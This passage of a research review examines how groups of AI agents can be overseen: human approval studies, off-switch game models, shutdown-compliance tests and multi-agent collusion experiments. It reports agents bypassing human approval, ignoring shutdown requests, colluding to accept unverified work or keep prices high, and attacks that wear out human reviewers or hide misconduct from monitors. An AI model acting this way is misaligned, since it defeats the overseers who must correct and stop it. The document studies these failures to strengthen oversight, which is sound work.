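| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

The obstacles reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, without lowering overall accuracy. But people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants found the system more complex with an obstacle, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might therefore choose one that leads people to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

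Deciding first takes little time when the decision is about one ingredient. With an agent's 40-step plan, the reviewer might have to plan the whole job. Adding even one minute to a two-minute review cuts the number of requests a reviewer can handle from 30 an hour to 20. In the earlier example, where 27 requests arrived each hour, the queue would then grow without limit.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried a lighter version with AI plans for writing tasks. Of their 214 participants, one group answered questions about a plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often. This was the only significant difference in overreliance,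 so neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but their results support it only weakly, because an analysis adjusting for differences between people and tasks linked it to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants rated getting both prompts as most helpful, although it did not measurably improve their judgement.

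*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers who must justify each approval may learn to get past the requirement by typing meaningless text.

There is better evidence about how users prefer to review work in batches than about how well they catch errors that way. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 users preferred to check in at important milestones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result, because one early error could force them to start again. The choice of agent can also save reviewers' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems that were almost equally accurate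 on their own but needed different amounts of human review, 39.2% and 29.6%, to reach the same reliability.

Planted errors already work as a measuring tool, since both Anthropic's testers and Dissanayake's programmers faced them. Whether they keep people alert is less certain. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a reviewer sees 240 a day, a real one appears about every four days. Planting one error a day would make bad requests five times as common, which might hold the reviewer's attention better. The employer could also use the planted errors to measure how well approval works. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 in a month probably has a true catch rate between 58% and 92%, which is imprecise but far better than a guess. The drawbacks are some wasted time and workplace surveillance, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge employers could misuse.

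The decline after 50 requests is a reason to try breaks and rotation, but it does not show how long a break people need, or whether changing tasks works as well as rest. Rotation can also leave reviewers knowing less about what a long-running agent has done so far. The argument for separating roles is mostly common sense about incentives. Separation requires an extra salary, and it removes from the review the person who knows best what the agent was supposed to do.

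### Will people adapt, or tools improve?

Some evidence supports the hope that people will adapt. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants resolved 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. Mitchell and colleagues are right that agents are harder to judge than search results, but their doubt that people will have time to adapt is less convincing, because a few minutes of feedback may have been enough to produce this large improvement. However, users seldom get such feedback, because they can't learn from errors that nobody notices. In the experiment, participants' confidence also predicted their success no better in the second round than in the first.

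Explanations alone won't solve the problem, as Mitchell and colleagues rightly tell those who expect better tools to do so. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. But they underrate tools that do the checking themselves, such as auto mode. Auto mode still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users know what they consented to, so it would be better for them to focus on whether they consented to a command than on whether it is dangerous.

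The most ambitious objection is that better-aligned agents will make review unnecessary. The reply about people's preference for agreeable answers is reasonable, and Mitchell and colleagues add that perfect agents are unrealistic, but neither point shows that review will stay as necessary as it is now. If p is the share of actions that are harmful and q the share of those a reviewer catches, the harm that gets through is p × (1 − q). Suppose better training makes harmful actions ten times rarer, and reviewers become so complacent that they catch none. Less harm would still get through if reviewers had been catching less than 90% before, as they were in the experiments. But this argument covers only mistakes by single agents.

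### Better reviewers and other people's agents

Most of these repairs do little about harms that come from a combination of actions rather than from any one of them. Ana approved the price of 18 for her shop. If she had first written down the price she would choose herself, she would probably have written 18 too. A question about hidden assumptions would not have given her a reason to lower the price.

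Separating roles could help a little more. A firm could assign price approval to a compliance officer whose pay does not depend on profit margins and who would lose more from an investigation than from a price war. The officer would still need to see the whole market, and the owners would have to accept lower profits. Inside one firm, an employer can plant harmful combinations as well as single errors to test whether people who review in batches notice them.

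Auto mode includes one check designed for groups of agents. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so even an unauthorised task can look approved. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover and the second agent's actions before its results go back. This covers agents working for the same user, but not an agreement between two firms' agents.

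Other people's agents can also exploit the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. In a negotiation, a supplier's agent might propose sixty trivial changes to a contract and then an expensive one, each of which the buyer's manager has to approve. Reviewing faster would not protect the manager, but the buyer could limit how many changes any supplier may propose in a day and have a colleague who has approved none of them read the finished contract from the beginning.

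## Whether a group of agents can be stopped

If approval fails, a person can still try to halt the agents. With a single agent, success depends on whether the agent leaves its off switch alone. Researchers have used game theory to work out when an agent that pursues a goal has a reason to be corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown.

### One agent and an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

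Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 40 or −60 to the human. Acting immediately yields −10 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring yields half of 40, or 20. The robot has a reason to wait because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

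Real reviewers make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring yields

½ × (1 − e) × 40 − ½ × e × 60 = 20 − 50e,

which falls to 0 at e = 0.4. Above that, the robot does better to switch itself off, which is at least harmless. But suppose the action is worth 60 or costs 40. Acting immediately now yields 10 and deferring yields 30 − 50e, so above e = 0.4 the robot does better to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

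An agent's incentive to evade review also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. Wrongly refusing good actions gives the agent a reason to evade review, but careless approval does not, because a human who approves everything leaves the robot with 10, exactly what it would get by acting alone. Careless approval, the main weakness of the reviewers in the experiments on coding agents, still lets harm through.

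A confident robot also has less reason to wait for human approval. A robot that sees a 90% chance that its action is worth 40 and a 10% chance that it is worth −60 defers only if the human errs less than one time in seven. Designers could make robots less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident robot is ineffective. They also point out that in their model the robot can learn only from the human. A robot with other sources of information might gain by disabling its off switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

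Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human error, because the patterns in the original paper are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In its example, only the assistant can see what kind of code it is about to run, and only the user knows which software version the computer has. Modern code crashes the old version, so if the assistant asks about everything, a user with the old version has to refuse everything. The best combination of strategies for the assistant and user earns 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks.

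### Two agents that would each defer alone

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents with one human overseer. The agents choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. They all receive the same payoff, though they may disagree about what it will be. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. The group is corrigible only if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting.

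Two agents that would each pass this test alone can fail it together, even though neither has changed its goal. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that each agent has an action worth either 60 or −40 and that the human errs 30% of the time. Alone, each agent gets 15 by waiting and 10 by acting, so it waits. Now suppose that carrying out both actions brings an extra 20. If the first agent expects the second to act, its own action will add either 80 or −20. Acting then yields 30 and waiting yields 25, so it acts. The second agent reasons in the same way.

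Without the extra 20, the problem disappears. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the effects of the agents' actions add up, a group of individually corrigible agents is always corrigible. The other agents' contribution is then the same whichever option an agent chooses, so it doesn't affect how that agent's options compare. But they call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail if the effects deviate even slightly from a simple sum.

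The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, and is quite unsure about both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each cell in the table gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

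| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to ask (0.49 rather than 0.48). If both ask, agent 1 can gain a little by launching instead (0.41 rather than 0.39), and agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 rather than 0.03). Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent that asks expects to lose money.

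This failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, asking would be at least as good as launching, whatever the agents believed. Better reviewers would therefore help here, though they do little about harms that no single approval reveals.

Agents that answer to different people may have stronger reasons to act first. An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* imagines two countries whose agents detect the same cyber threat. If both agents wait for their governments, each country gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act. A government that inspected only its own agent could not tell which to expect.

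### Agents that can ask for supervision

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model two agents, each of which either chooses between two actions or asks a human to choose for it. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, but they know how often the human chooses rationally. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the system corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both agents to ask the human.

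If the agents cannot interfere with each other, they prefer to ask more as the human becomes more rational, as one would expect. But they may be unsure whether they are in such a game or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best move depends on the other's. For some beliefs about which game it is, an agent asks *less* often as the human becomes more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues say such effects are hard to predict by intuition, and they advise designers to calculate where the agents will ask before relying on them to ask.

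Dable-Heath and colleagues also analyse an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make the defender ask the human. If the human picks at random, the defender never strictly prefers to ask. The model's assumptions favour human oversight, because the human sees the attacker's move before answering and the attacker doesn't know that the human exists. But the researchers still expect defenders to ask less as the number of attackers and possible actions grows.

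### Do today's agents fit these models?

Some of the conditions are common. When agents share a budget, a server or a market, their combined effect is rarely just the sum of their separate effects, and reviewers certainly make mistakes. An agent may also expect more from its own work than from another's. Whether it can bypass approval depends on the software around it. If that software carries out an action only after a person approves it, the agent cannot act alone unless it finds another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

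The assumption that agents choose whatever has the highest expected payoff is much harder to defend, because a language model shouldn't be expected to notice the difference between 0.39 and 0.41. Real agents can also often talk to each other, and in some of Anthropic's experiments rival agents agreed on a truce and called for a human. The theory therefore can't predict how often groups of LLM agents will evade oversight, but it does provide a counterexample, which is enough to prove that testing each agent alone can't rule out evasion by the group. Researchers could test the prediction by giving LLM agents the two advertising campaigns and an optional "ask the manager" tool, then comparing how often they use the tool alone and together.

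Tests of single agents show that they usually obey an order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check whether each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Some models kept working to finish a task that was nearly done. Others treated the request as suspicious but did not check it.

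These rates matter more when there are many agents. If 45 agents each had an independent 1.4% chance of carrying on, at least one would carry on 47% of the time. Copies of one model would probably fail together more often, so a complete stop would be more likely, but when a stop failed, more agents would carry on at once.

Claude Fable 5 obeyed every shutdown request on the command-line tasks, but ignored 23% of them when Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking. Agents can also stop too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 false shutdown orders the researchers planted in files and other data. In a group, one agent could halt the rest with such a message, so people need a way to prove that an order comes from them.

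An owner can also end an agent's program without the agent's cooperation. This is the surest way to stop a group of agents that one firm runs, provided the firm also finds any scripts the agents have left running. The firm can't stop other firms' agents this way.

### Agents that learn to wave each other's work through

If people want to use the agents again, stopping the group is not enough. The best evidence on what happens after a group is stopped comes from an experiment in which two agents check each other's work. Cahyono (2026) ran it in *Sticky Collusion*, using a shorter version of a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang.

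Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a different piece of code for errors. They exchange short messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the other's complete log, a record of every step it took. But a log has at least 2,000 characters and a message can have only 200, and in Cahyono's version each agent sends two messages per round. The log never fits, so an agent that follows the rule must reject.

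The reward favours breaking the rule. An agent gets 10 points for accepting the other's work when it is correct or rejecting it when it is wrong. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) found that the work was correct about 87% of the time with the model studied, so accepting blindly would earn 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Agents that follow the rule are repeatedly told they were wrong, and they carry this feedback into later rounds in their memory. In Shi's experiments, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Researchers call this collusion, though the agents often start doing it separately, without explicit agreement.

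Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two rounds, then saved each pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted, with 15 saved histories for each model.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
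| Reward ends, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to keep it going. With the penalty, accepting could never earn more than rejecting, but the penalty had little effect unless a message named the violation. Even then, two of the three models mostly kept colluding.

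Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped the collusion when the reward was also removed, because the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The agent that stayed still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both cases. When the replacement was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

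Wiping both memories stopped the collusion every time, but deleting only part of them usually did not. Cahyono separately deleted the agents' chat, their private notes and the reasons for their verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6 Luna, which went back to rejecting when its chat was deleted.

Repairing the fault worked immediately. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent and planted errors in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, although she still remembered colluding.

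### What a late intervention has to change

A person who discovers such a pattern would do better to stop both agents, find out why following the rule did not work, and fix that before restarting them. The more natural responses, punishing the pattern or removing the agent that seems responsible, were weaker remedies in this experiment. If the cause is unclear, wiping every agent's memory is safer than wiping one, though the owner should first save a copy of the memories for the investigation. Planting some faulty work afterwards would show whether the agents are really checking again.

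The cause is often harder to fix than a message limit. Agents that keep prices high are in a market that rewards it, and clearing their memory may not restore competition. In a small pilot, Cahyono replaced agents that had colluded on prices with fresh ones, and the new agents' opening prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. When the agents belong to different firms, nobody can clear all their memories.

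Intervening early should be easier, and there are warning signs. According to Luo and colleagues, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a private note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. The agents may also answer honestly if asked. In another of Cahyono's pilots, an auditor asked colluding GPT-6 Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived. None of their 60 answers was a lie, although telling the truth lost their partner 10 points.

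The experiment used small, cheap models, but collusion also forms in much larger ones. Luo and colleagues calculate from Shi's data that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 82% of rounds on a subset of the tasks. It also had the highest task success of the ten models, and blind acceptance is more rewarding when agents are right more often. It is still unknown whether collusion is equally persistent in large models. Persistence may also depend on the task. When five GPT-6 Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended reduced collusion to 1 round in 25. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, and pairs that take longer to start may stop more readily.

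These results also complicate the objection that the off-switch models assume ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner that cared only about the reward and the rule would have started rejecting again when told that the reward had ended, but most of these agents did not. Imperfect reasoning can therefore make a group harder to correct, as well as less likely to work out how to get around a human.

Developers can also train the habit out beforehand. Luo and colleagues rewarded agents for basing their verdicts on evidence, even when a blind guess would have been right. Collusion in the open model Qwen3.6-27B fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. When the researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained one in 69%. A firm could train its own agent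 this way, but the other firm's untrained agent would go on accepting unchecked work.

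## Safeguards in the rules under which agents meet

A firm can retrain or restart only its own agents, but a marketplace's rules can bind every agent that trades there. Some rules make an action impossible. In the simulated workplace where agents gave customers more credit than the firm's $40 limit allowed, software that kept a running total could have refused the third $15 credit, however distracted the reviewer was. Other rules leave the action possible but penalise it. These rules are needed when software can't recognise a breach in advance, as with the three shops that all charge 18.

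### Identity and reputation

A penalty has no effect if nobody knows whose agent to penalise. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identity, linked to a named owner. A cryptographic credential lets the other side check who owns the agent. It can also confirm a single fact, such as whether a buyer has enough money, without revealing the buyer's bank balance. Payment firms have built early versions. In Mastercard's scheme, the merchant and both parties' banks can tell that an agent made the purchase.

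Identity also makes reputation possible. An agent that buys once from a stranger loses little by cheating, because the two will probably never meet again. A shared record lets later partners respond to what the agent did to earlier ones. Take the payoffs of the two banks again, and suppose an agent meets a new partner every round. A share r of partners look up its record and defect against known cheats, while the rest cooperate with anyone. An agent that always cheats gets 5 in the first round and then averages 5 − 4r. Cooperating is at least as good if

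3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(5 − 4r) / (1 − δ), and so r × δ ≥ 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, at least 56% of partners have to check the record. Anthropic describes today's agents as having "no reputation to lose", which amounts to an r of zero.

Showing agents more about each other's past behaviour can make them cooperate less. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) had 20 agents play this game with their neighbours in a network for 20 rounds. Agents that saw only the last moves in each pairing cooperated 62% of the time. When they also saw both players' overall cooperation records, the rate fell to 11%. When they saw the average record of their neighbours instead, it rose to 76%. It reached 88% when a separately trained program chose what to show each agent. Chen and colleagues think that long records made agents less forgiving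 of partners who had defected. They ran each condition only ten times, and they used Llama 3 70B, so newer models may react differently. But the designer of a reputation system evidently has to decide what to show agents, and perhaps when to remove old defections from the record.

Owners can also fake a reputation by registering many agents that praise one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that researchers traced the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or 88 agents per person. Linking each identity to a verified person or company would expose such groups, but this is hard to do at scale. An honest record can also mislead if an agent behaves well on small deals and then cheats on a large one. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give praise too much weight.

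A good reputation may also be the wrong kind. A seller known for never undercutting its competitors is a reliable cartel partner.

### How often does an inspector have to look?

Suppose an agent's owner gains g from misconduct that nobody notices. If an inspector finds it, the owner ends up worse off by L than if the agent had behaved honestly. The inspector checks a random share s of cases and always recognises misconduct. Cheating then yields, on average,

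(1 − s) × g − s × L,

which is zero or less when

s ≥ g / (g + L).

If g is 1 and L is 9, checking 10% of cases is enough. The 45 agents that took 2,700 consequential actions an hour would then need 270 checks an hour and nine reviewers instead of 90, and no action would have to wait. If L were 99, checking 1% would be enough, and one reviewer could do the job.

The result depends heavily on detection. If the inspector recognises only a share d of the misconduct in the cases checked, the condition becomes s ≥ g / (d × (g + L)). An inspector who recognises 80% has to check 12.5% of cases. One who recognises only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the professional testers refused, would have to check 74%. If the inspector recognises only 5%, checking every case would deter cheating only if L were at least 19 times g. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer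 guarantees that the owner will avoid a penalty. If the inspector recognises 80% of misconduct but also penalises one in ten of the honest cases checked, the required share rises from 12.5% to 14%.

The marketplace also has to be able to collect the penalty. An owner who can abandon an identity and register another loses only what the old one was worth. If that loss is 1, the inspector has to check half of all cases. A deposit that the owner forfeits after a breach would raise L again.

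The formula also assumes that someone responds to the penalty. Agents may not respond, since an unexplained penalty had little effect on them in "Sticky Collusion". An agent's owner may still respond by changing its instructions or buying a different model, but that takes longer.

Penalties do little to prevent mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong database gains nothing from it, so g is zero and a penalty can't make the deletion less attractive. For such actions, a hard limit or prior approval is still the better safeguard.

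### Penalties compared with a ban

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties against collusion in a simulated market. Two agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. Each agent chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The agents could not talk to each other.

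The experiment follows an earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms had a reason to collude. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and another for 50, but the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. If both firms compete in both products, the prices settle at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each making only the product it makes more cheaply, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

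The researchers ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, software checked the public sales figures for signs of market division and applied published penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. It could regain its standing by competing again. Every round, the agents' prompts included a notice of their status and the penalties.

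With Lin's numbers, each firm gains 356 a round by dividing the market and pays 630 for a first fine. Dividing the market stops being profitable if a fine follows at least 56% of the time, or 20% of the time if the fine is set at the top rate. This is the inspection condition with L = F − g, because a firm that keeps its gain g and pays a fine F is worse off by the difference.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published penalties |
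| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it (3.60 compared with 2.93). The penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations of models, three of which were mixed pairs.

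The software acted in 81 of the 90 games, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of penalties alone did not make the firms compete. Most firms apparently moved towards dividing the market, then either changed course or paid fines.

An important weakness of the result is that the software triggered penalties using much the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score the games, so agents could improve their score by making their output look balanced, even if customers gained little. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves probably account for some of that. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which gave the agents fresh feedback every round while the ban stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that real markets have more than two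 firms and allow them to communicate.

The experiment also did not include human approval. A fourth set of games, in which a person at each firm approved every quantity, would allow a direct comparison of the two safeguards. An approver who saw only their own firm's profits would have little reason to object to a divided market.

### Where to send a scarce inspector

Software can check public sales figures every round at almost no cost. Many other checks need experts, and an organisation has to decide where to send the few it has. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning this as a security game. The defender first commits to a plan that covers different targets with different probabilities. The attacker learns those probabilities, but not where the defender will be on a given day, and picks the most profitable target.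 US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such plans to schedule patrols.

Suppose one auditor can examine either payments or refunds each day. An agent gains 6 from undetected cheating on payments and 2 on refunds, and loses 4 if caught on either. By the inspection condition, the auditor has to examine payments on at least 6/10 of days and refunds on at least 2/6. These add up to 93%, so one auditor is enough. Choosing at random each day, with a 5/8 chance of examining payments and a 3/8 chance of examining refunds, deters cheating on both. Splitting the days equally would not, because cheating on payments would still gain 1 on average. A fixed rota would be worse, since an agent that could predict the schedule could cheat on whatever the auditor was not examining that day.

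Kim and colleagues suggest three uses: checking the human feedback that developers train models on, assigning reviewers to test a model in fields such as medicine and law, and deciding which model to trust with which task. The attacker can be a person who corrupts the feedback or a stand-in for the worst that could go wrong. Planning for an attacker who knows the probabilities is deliberately pessimistic, but a plan that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

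The proposal includes no experiment, and AI fits the model less well than airports do. An airport has a known list of entrances, but nobody can list everything an agent might do or say how much harm each failure would do. In the standard model, the damage depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender is there. That leaves out harm from a combination of actions, such as agents jointly holding a price, unless the planner treats the whole market as a target.

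### Limits on speed and numbers

Rate limits prevent agents from flooding a shared system. If each of ten agents may send at most 100 requests an hour, none can gain by sending 200. The operator could also charge a fee for each request. Suppose the system accepts 100 requests an hour, chosen at random, and each accepted request is worth £1 to its sender. If each of the ten agents sends 100, one more request adds about 9p to its sender's expected gain. A fee of 9p therefore removes the reason to send more, and a higher fee would lead agents to send fewer.

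Other limits apply to the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest capping how many copies an agent can start, how much each may spend and how long it may run. They also recommend that stopping an agent automatically stop the copies it started. A time limit is a useful backup because it stops a copy even if the order to stop never reaches it.

An owner who registers ten agents gets ten allowances, so a limit per agent works only if the operator knows which agents share an owner. Limits also do little to prevent high prices. Even if a marketplace allowed only one price change a day, δ would be about 0.9997 for the firm that earlier set prices every hour, still far above the 2/3 that three sellers need to keep prices high.

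### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker pauses activity when a measured total crosses a limit, as the futures exchange's software did in 2010. It suits harm that appears only in the total. Suppose many shoppers' agents switch insurer whenever a cheaper offer appears. One insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of customers arrive at once, the insurer raises its price to cope, and they all leave. The comparison site could slow the switching when it passed a certain rate, and stop it for an hour if that did not help. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay before each transaction takes effect, which would give insurers time to adjust.

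A lower limit catches faults sooner but stops trading by mistake more often. Suppose a shop's hourly orders follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A limit of 1,200 would stop trading by mistake about once every two days. A limit of 1,400 would do so about once in three and a half years, but a fault that added 300 orders an hour would run for about six hours on average before triggering it. These figures assume that each hour is independent. Agents that react alike to the same news produce more sudden surges, and so more false alarms.

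Proposals also differ on how much to reveal. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers for pauses secret so that agents can't stay just below them. The governance system in *Institutional AI* is public by design, so that firms know the consequences they face and outsiders can check that those consequences were applied. A marketplace could publish its rules and penalties but inspect at random times, so that firms can't predict when they will be checked. Triggers for automatic pauses are harder to keep secret, because an agent can find them by trial and error.

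### Testing the group before release

A marketplace can require sellers to test their agents together before they trade. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm without access to a joint test build a range of plausible competing agents and test its own agent against them, although the results then depend on the firm's guesses about its competitors. Even a joint test could be difficult to set up if suppliers use incompatible standards.

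If agents form no cartel in 300 independent test games, the true rate of cartel formation could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a thousand markets like the test could contain ten cartels.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can check this by changing only what the prompt says about monitoring, telling some agents that they are being evaluated and others that nobody is watching. If the agents told that nobody is watching collude more, the good behaviour of the others is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a real market.

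Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of other agents and six months later competes with dozens for scarce places. The marketplace would have to repeat its tests as agents join or change models. It may not know when a seller has changed models unless its rules require sellers to report the change.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

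Monitors built on language models can read far more than people can, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But a monitor may miss the same things as the agent it monitors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, covers more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

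Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%, but if the second misses half of what the first misses, 10% gets past both. A firm can measure the combined miss rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both monitors, which is more informative than each monitor's score alone.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that supervising models share biases with the agents they supervise because both represent information in similar ways. They recommend that supervisors draw on different kinds of evidence and have separate powers. In a marketplace, one monitor could read messages and another could analyse prices, with neither able to overrule the other's alarm.

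The software that detected collusion in the Cournot experiment applied fixed thresholds to the quantities the firms sold. It used no language model, so agents could not change its result through persuasion. But it could detect only the patterns its designers had chosen to measure. A language model might detect an unexpected scheme in the agents' messages, so the two methods complement each other.

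Monitoring can also teach agents to hide misconduct rather than avoid it, if developers reward them for not setting off alarms. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. They also warn that training models for greater capability may make the models' reasoning harder for people to read. That risk strengthens the case for hard limits such as spending caps, which work even if no one can follow an agent's reasoning.

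### What people still have to do

Somebody has to choose the limits. Whether a firm should allow $40 or $60 of credit per customer depends on what the firm values, so an agent can't simply calculate the answer. In the Cournot experiment, researchers chose the penalties after trial runs. In a real market, sellers and customers would probably disagree about the penalties.

People also have to decide exceptional cases. The software in that experiment refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. The operator of a real marketplace might want a person to decide whether to exclude a seller, and a seller wrongly fined by the software would want to appeal to a person. Such cases are far rarer than ordinary actions, so reviewers could spend an hour on each instead of two minutes.

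When a rule fails, somebody has to find out why and change it. Reid and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance who is responsible for each system, because investigators may find no single action that caused the harm. They also suggest leaving some ordinary decisions to people so that they keep the skills to judge difficult ones. This would partly answer Bainbridge's objection that operators lose their skill when a machine does all the work.

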